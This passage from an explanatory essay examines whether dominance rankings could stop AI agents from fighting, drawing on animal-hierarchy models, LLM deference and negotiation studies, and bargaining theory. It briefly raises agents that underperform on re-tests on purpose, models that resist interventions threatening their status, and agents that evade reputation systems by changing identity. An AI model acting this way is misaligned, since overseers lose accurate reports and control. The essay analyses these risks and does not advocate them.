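In preliminary experiments with faster learning, agents settled at one rank for a while and then moved to another. Fast updating helps a ranking keep up with changes in ability, but when abilities are fixed, as in this game, it only makes ranks more sensitive to luck.

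The rules also make revolts hard to study. Each round is a complete game, so the agents never learn to accept a loss now for a better rank later. A revolt can be worthwhile for an animal that will keep meeting the same opponent for a long time, but these agents would behave as if they would never meet that opponent again.

The game would be a much better test if, halfway through training, the experimenter let one low-ranking agent win some of its fights, getting 5 for a win and −10 for a loss. Fighting would then score better on average than yielding, which gets −2, if the agent's chance of winning were above 8/15, or about 53%. The experimenter could raise the chance to 80% and count the rounds before the agent moved up in rank. An agent that had almost stopped playing hawk would take a long time to discover that it could now win most fights.

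### Agents that differ in strength

*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) describes and extends a model Leimar published in 2021, in which fighting ability does matter. The simulated animals live in groups of eight and differ in fighting ability. When two meet, each gets an impression of their relative strength, about half of which reflects a real difference and half of which is error. Each then chooses to be aggressive or to submit, and learns from the result.

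An animal's readiness to be aggressive depends on three things: a score it has learned for opponents in general, a score it has learned for this particular opponent, and its current impression. If the first two scores are g and s, its preference for aggression is

f × g + (1 − f) × s + (a weight × the current impression),

where f is the degree of generalisation. A logistic curve turns this preference into a probability. Suppose that f is 0.25, that the animals look evenly matched, and that a defeat lowers both scores from 0 to −2. The loser's chance of being aggressive falls from 50% to 12% against the same opponent, and to 38% against a stranger. One formula thus produces both a memory of a particular rival and a loser effect.

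Fighting also provides information about strength, because the weaker animal receives a larger penalty. Apart from random variation, an animal's penalty for each round of fighting is e raised to the power of its opponent's ability minus its own. Two equal animals each receive a penalty of 1. If one is stronger by 0.5, which is one standard deviation in the model, its penalty is 0.61 and its opponent's is 1.65. The weaker animal finds aggression less rewarding, so it learns to submit.

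Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was mostly between 0.85 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. It fell to 0.75–0.80 when only the top animal gained anything from its rank, because the others then had less reason to establish an order among themselves.

Rank usually reflects fighting ability in Leimar and Bshary's model, whereas in Rachum and colleagues' game of Chicken it reflects only chance. But a ranking based on strength is more vulnerable to changes in strength, and Leimar and Bshary's model tests this only in a limited way. Injuries gradually reduce an animal's effective ability during the season, but no animal grows stronger.

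When Leimar and Bshary removed all costs of fighting, no hierarchy formed. The animals kept fighting, and their reproductive success no longer depended on their ability. In the 2021 model, very strong winner and loser effects could also slow or prevent the formation of a hierarchy, especially in larger groups. An animal that generalises too much learns a lot about its own record but too little about its current opponent.

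The modellers let the degree of generalisation and the speed of learning evolve over thousands of simulated generations. In one version of a later model of this kind, from *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, generalisation settled at only about 0.08. Evolution can also change what an animal finds rewarding. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) found in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* that learners in Hawk–Dove and similar games readily evolve biased valuations of their own actions. By contrast, Rachum and colleagues' agents learned from exactly the payoffs in the table. Agents with the same learning algorithm could reach different rankings if their designers gave them different rewards for winning.

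### Telling a language model its rank

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, may behave as if they had a rank even without this kind of training, because they have learned from a huge amount of human writing about bosses and subordinates. Barkett tested this in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) by adapting a 1972 experiment on people. Two models read the same film review and each rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). They were then told each other's status, shown both ratings, and allowed to revise their own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating more than 0.01 towards its partner's.

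Barkett used two weak models from OpenAI, GPT-4.1-nano and the older and less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. In the first two rows of the table, both partners were copies of GPT-4.1-nano. In the other rows, the first partner was GPT-4.1-nano and the second was GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Pair | Status labels (first / second) | First deferred | Second deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Senior / junior | 24% | 59% |
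| Identical | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Different | Senior / junior | 37% | 78% |
| Different | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Different | None | 76% | 75% |
| Different | Junior / senior | 77% | 74% |

(The results come from about 500 trials per condition, although the methods section gives 50.)

When two identical models were labelled "junior" and "senior", the junior deferred in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. This 35-point gap appeared when the instructions assigned explicit roles and stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot study that described only the models' credentials and expertise, the gap was 6 points and not statistically significant. Copies with equal status deferred about equally often. As Barkett points out, the models may have been following an instruction rather than reacting to a partner's prestige. They did not have to work out the ranking or learn it from earlier results.

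Barkett concludes that capability mattered more than the label when the two agents were different models. Calling the weaker model "senior" and the stronger one "junior" did not reverse the pattern in the third row. Both deferred in about three quarters of trials, and the "junior" did so only 3 percentage points more often.

The label failed in that condition, but capability was probably not the reason. If the models had been deferring to the more capable partner, GPT-3.5-turbo should have deferred much more than GPT-4.1-nano when their labels were equal, but the difference was only 2 points. Each model also saw only the label and a single number from its partner, so it probably could not have known which of them was more capable.

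Barkett's main evidence for an effect of capability is that GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 78% of trials, compared with 44% for GPT-4.1-nano when paired with a copy of itself. But GPT-3.5-turbo may simply revise its answers more readily than GPT-4.1-nano does. Pairing GPT-3.5-turbo with a copy of itself would have tested this. Copies of the same model may also give the same rating more often, and a model cannot move towards a rating it already shares. This could explain why GPT-4.1-nano deferred much more often to a weaker partner than to its own copy.

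A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1-nano is less likely to change its answer when told it is senior, and that labels have little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo. If both models already changed their answers in most trials where they disagreed, a "junior" label could hardly have made them defer more.

Even a clearer result would only show deference in judgement, because the models were not competing for anything and neither lost anything by keeping its original judgement. Changing one's mind about a film review can be a sensible response to a second opinion, but a subordinate hen gives up her grain without being persuaded that it belongs to the other hen. Each trial also used fresh copies of the models with no memory of earlier trials, so past results could not influence later ones.

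The order in which a prompt names agents may act as a status label. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the agent listed first tended towards always defecting, and the agent listed second more often towards always cooperating. It suggests that models treat being named first as a sign of higher status. If so, an arbitrary difference settles who gives way, as in Maynard Smith and Parker's rule. An experimenter who always lists the same agent first could mistake the effect of list order for a ranking that the agents had worked out themselves.

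### Memory and rivalry in newer experiments

A language model can use past results if the experimenter includes them in its prompt. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent with one of five fixed strategies. Before each move, the model saw the payoffs and the results of up to ten previous rounds. The researchers then estimated, sentence by sentence as the model reasoned, what kind of opponent it thought it was facing and how likely it was to defect.

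In one example, the opponent always cooperated. By round 14, once the model had become confident of this, its probability of defecting rose sharply. The model had evidently used its record of the opponent to decide to take advantage of it.

This is not yet evidence that a model would learn to yield. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, so a player that recognises an aggressive opponent has no reason to back down. In the Hawk–Dove game, a player that recognises an aggressive opponent does better to play dove. The same ability to recognise opponents could therefore lead to exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to a stable ranking in Hawk–Dove.

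Other experiments give agents something to compete for. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), up to 60 agents in a simulated world with limited energy could share with or attack one another. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o shared at high rates over 1,000 steps and attacked occasionally. These totals are not enough to establish whether the agents formed a hierarchy, because the same number of attacks could come from a few agents that always attacked the same victims or from all agents equally.

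Early success may also build on itself. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes a simulated market in which language-model agents imitated their competitors while trying to stand out from them. A winner-takes-all pattern emerged, although product quality improved overall. A leading firm can keep winning because customers prefer it, even if its competitors are still just as willing to compete, so this pattern may not be a winner effect.

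*From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) builds self-reinforcement into its model. The agents follow simple rules and do not use language models. Each has a number for its social standing, and agents with higher standing more often become the "speaker" of a group, which raises their standing further. After Bonabeau's and Dugatkin's models, it is unsurprising that such a loop can produce a stable hierarchy, and we cannot tell from this result whether agents without the loop would develop one.

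Some work on artificial agents uses "hierarchy" to describe influence rather than dominance. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) measures how much each agent's actions would change if another agent's state changed slightly. An agent is a leader if others respond to it more than it responds to them. The agents share a goal, so a follower loses nothing by following. The method also gives each agent a single score, so it cannot detect a cycle.

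*Serious Games* (2025) uses the Hawk–Dove game to simulate encounters between humans and AI systems. It suggests that neither cooperation nor competition will dominate and that the balance will depend on how harmful conflict is. However, both the humans and the AI systems in the simulation are simple agents whose traits the modeller chose. The game predicts a mixture of hawks and doves for any players when fighting is harmful enough, so this result is not evidence about how real AI systems behave.

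None of these experiments follows a group of language-model agents from their first disputes to a settled ranking. According to *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), simulations with language models have mostly dealt with short-term coordination or exchanges between two agents, and few studies have examined how authority develops over the long term.

An experiment of this kind would have to choose carefully what agents remember. Suppose an agent loses one damaging fight, then yields to the same opponent ten times in a row. If it sees only the last ten rounds, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, it can no longer see the fight. It can still see that the opponent attacks every time, which is a reason to keep yielding, but it has no evidence about which of them would win a fight.

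## Could a settled ranking prevent conflict between AI agents?

Unlike a hen, which either takes the grain or leaves it, AI agents that compete for money, customers or computing time could also negotiate a split. A ranking could help them estimate what each would get in a fight. Bargaining theorists call what each party gets without an agreement the disagreement point, and no party should accept less.

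### Bargaining from a record of past fights

Suppose agents A and B have to divide 100. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 and each side loses 10. Based on their past contests, A has an 80% chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. By fighting, A can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and B can expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. These expected payoffs add up to 80, so an agreement saves 20. If they split the saving equally, A gets 80 and B gets 20.

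Now suppose B has grown stronger and would now win half the time. Its fallback has risen to 40, so it rejects 20. A's true fallback is now also 40, so both would prefer any deal that gives B between 40 and 60 to a fight. But A still relies on the record and sees no reason to offer so much. B can say it has become stronger, but it would gain from saying so even if that were false.

A might risk a fight even if it suspects that the record is out of date. Suppose it can make one final offer. If it offers just over 40, B accepts whether or not it has improved, and A keeps about 60. If it offers just over 10, A keeps about 90 if B has not improved, but if B has improved, they fight, which is worth 40 to A. The low offer is better for A on average if the chance that B has improved is below 60%. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the same trade-off between states, in which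 the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

The record can still prevent a fight if it is inaccurate, as long as the error is no larger than the cost of fighting as a share of the prize. If the agents split the saving from not fighting equally, each gets a share of the prize equal to its recorded chance of winning. A fight costs 10% of the prize, so B gains by fighting only if its true chance is above 30%, which is 10 percentage points higher than its recorded chance.

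The rank convention leaves less room for error here because it gives the whole prize to A, so B would do better by fighting whenever its chance of winning was above 10%. Agents that can divide what they want should therefore find a ranking easier to accept than hens do.

### Why the stronger side might attack first

Better information would solve the problem described so far, but Powell's main argument is that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will be. The declining side may prefer to fight while still ahead, because the rising side cannot bind itself to honour a deal later.

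Suppose A and B now divide 100 in every round, and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, so all the rounds together are worth 1,000. A fight gives the winner everything from then on but destroys a tenth of it. A would win a fight today 80% of the time. Both agents know that B will get an upgrade before the next round, after which each would win half the time.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 900 = 720. If it waits, B will be able to get an average of 45 per round by fighting, so B will not accept less than that. The most A can get by waiting is the whole 100 today and 55 in every later round, which is worth 100 + 0.9 × 550 = 595. That is less than 720, so A attacks.

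Both would have done better with a permanent split of 77 to 23, which would be worth 770 to A and 230 to B, compared with 720 and 180 from fighting. B would promise this today. But after the upgrade, B could expect 450 from fighting and only 230 from keeping its promise, and A can work this out in advance.

In Powell's model, patient agents fight if D(1 − d) > d, where D is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that a fight destroys. If a fight destroys a tenth, a sudden fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. (With the weight of 90% used here, it takes about 15 points.)

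A slower change is less dangerous. If A's chance of winning fell from 80% to 50% in five equal steps, one per round, B could prevent a fight by letting A have the whole prize in the meantime. With four steps, even the whole prize would not be enough. AI agents may bargain so often that gradual progress changes their odds only slightly between rounds, but an agent whose owner replaces its underlying model overnight gets the whole improvement in one step.

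Powell finds the same problem when striking first is an advantage and when the prize is itself a source of power, as computing time could be for AI agents. If attacking raises an agent's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, being attacked lowers it by 6, and a fight destroys a tenth of the prize, at least one agent will prefer attacking to any proposed division. When the prize is a source of power, a single concession that makes the other side much stronger can lead to war, though a series of concessions that each make it slightly stronger need not.

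Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side does not reassure the other by limiting its own future power. States have sometimes done this by creating demilitarised zones or giving up weapons programmes. In the example, B could postpone its upgrade. It could also pay A 125 in advance, on top of the first round's 100. That would bring A up to the 720 it expects from fighting and still leave B with 280. Paying in advance might be easier for software agents than for states if a payment system can hold the money and release it automatically. But B would need to have 125 to spare, and A would need a way to check that B had postponed the upgrade.

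### How AI agents negotiate now

These arguments are about agents that calculate well. Researchers have tested how language models negotiate, but mostly over trades, where an agent that doesn't make a deal can only walk away. These experiments cannot show what an agent would do if it could take what it wanted by force.

The stronger model often gets the better deal. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. In two of four parallel markets, each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family also got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers.

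The pattern is less reliable between models from different companies. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how much demand there was for the product. Against the same seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 37.9% of the gains as a buyer and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model got only 27% when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model. A single ranking by capability would have predicted that GPT-5.2 would do better than GPT-5-mini, but not that the Qwen model would do so badly.

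Instructions mattered even more. The level of patience set in the agents' prompts explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. By contrast, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices. Patience may matter more than manner because it changes how much the agent thinks it will lose by waiting.

Some agents also appear not to compare an offer with their fallback. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable models accepted contracts in 19.2% of negotiations that lost money for a party that would have done better to refuse. Mid-level models did so in 0.6% and the best models never did. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what their partner valued but did not reliably use it to their advantage. Their final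 agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and less on what each side valued.

So if A opened with an offer of 20, a weak model in B's position might accept it even though it could expect to get 40 by fighting. An outdated ranking would then prevent a fight only because B accepted too little. If better models stop accepting such offers, rankings that seem to work today could start to cause fights.

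### Which agent does the record belong to?

A hen is still the same hen after it changes, but it is often unclear what should count as the same AI agent, and so what a record of past fights should be attached to.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the agent set up with instructions and tools, the program running at a given moment, and the authority a person or organisation has delegated to it. A record attached to the model would cover every copy, however different their tools and computing power, and would end when the developer retrained the model. A record attached to the agent's name would survive a change of model, even one that made the agent much stronger.

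*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes separating an agent's lasting parts, such as its declared identity and memory, from its replaceable ones, including its model and the device it runs on. This could help others recognise an agent after an upgrade. But most of its fighting ability probably comes from the replaceable parts, so the record should also state which model fought and count for less once the model changes. The paper's experiments did not follow an agent through a real upgrade.

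Many agents today have no identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. An outsider might be unable to tell apart two agents that use the same key, which would weaken any ranking that depends on recognition.

Agents may also have reasons to change their names. If newcomers start in the middle of the ranking, any agent below the middle gains by returning under a new name. If newcomers start at the bottom, this gain disappears, but every strong newcomer has to fight its way up. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that people could use cloned agents, or agents whose model they have swapped, to evade reputation systems. It proposes an identity that combines a fingerprint of the algorithm, a fingerprint of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic identity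 and a record of who is liable. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), such frameworks are at an early stage, and nobody can yet say whether they will work at scale.

A lasting identity would also help with Powell's problem, because B would have a reputation to lose by breaking its promise. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either protect its reputation or exploit it by cheating once and then starting again. The agent's choice depends on how quickly it can recover its reputation.

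In the earlier example, B gains 220 by breaking its promise to A. Suppose B also earns 50 per round from other partners, who would leave if it broke that promise. If B can win back their business under a new name after five rounds, it loses about 205 in the meantime and should break the promise. If recovery takes ten rounds, B loses about 326 and should keep the promise.

A deposit that B loses if it cheats can make up the difference. With five rounds to recover, a deposit of 20 would be enough. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also make honest work more expensive, so a larger deposit is not always better. Their results come from a mathematical model and do not yet show how real agents behave.

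### Can others check the record?

If only A and B know the result of their fight, it can help only them. A public record of results could settle disputes between agents that have never met, if they can trust it.

Some of the technology exists. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain with separate registries for agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work. These registries are meant for services, though, and customers' ratings can miss differences in strength entirely. In Project Deal, people rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06, even though Haiku got worse prices. A useful record would have to store what each side got as well as what people thought of it.

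An owner could also fake a record by making an agent fight its own copies. If each new identity starts at the average Elo rating and K is 20, the slower setting in the earlier example, an average agent could gain 240 points by winning fewer than 40 staged fights, each against a fresh identity. It would then appear to have an 80% chance of beating any average opponent. Counting only fights between agents with different verified owners would make such faking harder, which is another reason records depend on identity.

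### How fast and how consistent is the order?

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a ranking based on contests, because each model is tested alone, with no opponent and nothing at stake. The outcome of a real dispute would also depend on tools, computing power and access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index, also notes that developers can optimise their models for particular tests. Still, benchmarks are some of the best evidence on how often the order of AI models changes.

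The top-ranked AI model changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, the leader changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in the lead.

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. A later Epoch table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. Epoch recalculates all its scores as new results come in, so two models can swap places even if neither has changed. If agents used such a ranking to decide who yields, a recalculation could change which of them has to yield.

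Seven weeks may be long enough for a ranking to be useful. In the earlier Hawk–Dove example, a pair that needed seven fights to settle its ranking broke even after 28 encounters. Agents that met four times a week would break even in seven weeks, and agents that met every hour would do so in little more than a day. The ranking's usefulness then depends on whether one agent's chance of winning has changed by more than the cost of a fight in the meantime. We can't infer this from a new leader on a benchmark, because nobody has established how many points on the index correspond to a given chance of winning a dispute.

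The order also depends on the task. In OpenAI's own comparison table from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, when the models could use tools. Role matters even within negotiation. Liang and Xu found that Google's best model got 67% of the gains when it bought from other companies' models but 48% when it sold to them.

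Agents might therefore need separate rankings for different kinds of dispute. Each would be more relevant but would contain fewer results and take longer to reflect a change.

### Are fights costly enough?

If a fight takes 1 from each side instead of 10, the bargaining example allows for an error of only 1 percentage point. Less destructive fights also make Powell's problem worse. If a fight destroys 1% of the prize, patient agents should fight over a shift in power of just over 1 point.

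An AI agent could lose very little by fighting. Its owner can restore a damaged copy from a backup, and most of the harm may fall on people who own or depend on the systems it attacks. Without harm to the fighters, a hierarchy may not form, as in Leimar and Bshary's simulations. Making owners pay for damage could restore the incentive to avoid fights, but only if investigators can trace an agent to its owner and the agent takes its owner's costs into account.

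### The case for and against relying on rankings

The main advantage of a ranking is that agents can form and use one without a court or a central authority, as Rachum and colleagues' agents did. Once a ranking exists, it takes little effort to follow. As long as the record is accurate enough and fights are damaging enough, no agent gains by departing from the ranking, so nobody has to enforce it. This could matter if agents belong to companies or governments that do not trust a common judge.

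Even an accurate ranking can make inequality worse. If high-ranked agents get larger shares and spend them on more computing power, the difference in ability between them and low-ranked agents will grow. In Project Deal, people represented by the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, so people whose agents rank low might not object.

A public record also gives agents a reason to fight for their reputation, as in Johnstone's model. The design of the record can reduce this incentive. In an Elo system with accurate ratings, fighting leaves an agent's expected rating unchanged, because gains from wins and losses from defeats balance out on average. Only underrated agents should expect to gain, and their fights help correct the record. This works only if yielding or reaching an agreement does not count as a defeat, since otherwise agents would lose points for avoiding a fight.

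Barkett raises a further concern, that models that care about their status may resist interventions that threaten it. His experiment did not test this.

### Keeping a ranking up to date

A ranking's designers could re-test agents regularly, let old results expire, or replace the ranking with turn-taking. The experiments above tested none of these, but the bargaining example shows how they differ. Suppose that B's chance of winning may have risen from 20% to 50%, and that the agents start again from an equal split when a ranking expires.

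| | If B has risen to 50% | If B is still at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old ranking | B rejects 20 and fights | A gets 80, B gets 20 |
| Re-test | Each gets 50, minus the cost of the test | A gets 80, B gets 20, minus the cost of the test |
| Let the ranking expire | Each gets 50 | A rejects 50 and fights |
| Take turns | Each averages 50 | A refuses to wait for its turn and fights |

Only re-testing avoids a fight in both cases. If a fight is ten times as bad for each side as a test, testing is worthwhile when there is more than a one in ten chance that the record is wrong enough to cause a fight. That chance is highest just after an agent gets a new model, so it would make sense to test then instead of on fixed dates.

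A test has to resemble a real dispute closely enough to predict who would win one. The tested agent also has to be the one that later negotiates, since an owner could submit a strong model for the test and then use a cheaper one. A test can also make Powell's problem worse. If it shows that B is improving quickly but has not yet caught up, A has a reason to attack before B catches up. That would give B a reason to do badly on the test on purpose.

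Expiry is simpler because it needs only a date, and it limits how long a lucky win can count. But the date is hard to choose. A ranking that expires too early causes more fights than it prevents, because the pair has to fight again to replace it, while one that lasts too long may be wrong before it expires. It would be safer for expiry to trigger a test than to return both agents to an equal split.

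Turn-taking needs no record of strength that could go out of date. A shared counter would be enough to show whose turn it is, although agents that can change their names could still claim that they have not had their turn. In the example, turn-taking is stable as long as neither agent would win more than 60% of fights, because at 60% fighting brings in an average of 50, the same as taking turns. A stronger agent would be satisfied with four turns out of five, but somebody would then need to know how strong it was.

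Turn-taking and ranking could work together. Turn-taking suits agents of similar strength, which are also the hardest to rank correctly and the most likely to change places. The ranking could then settle only disputes between agents of very different strength, where small errors or improvements would rarely change which one should yield.
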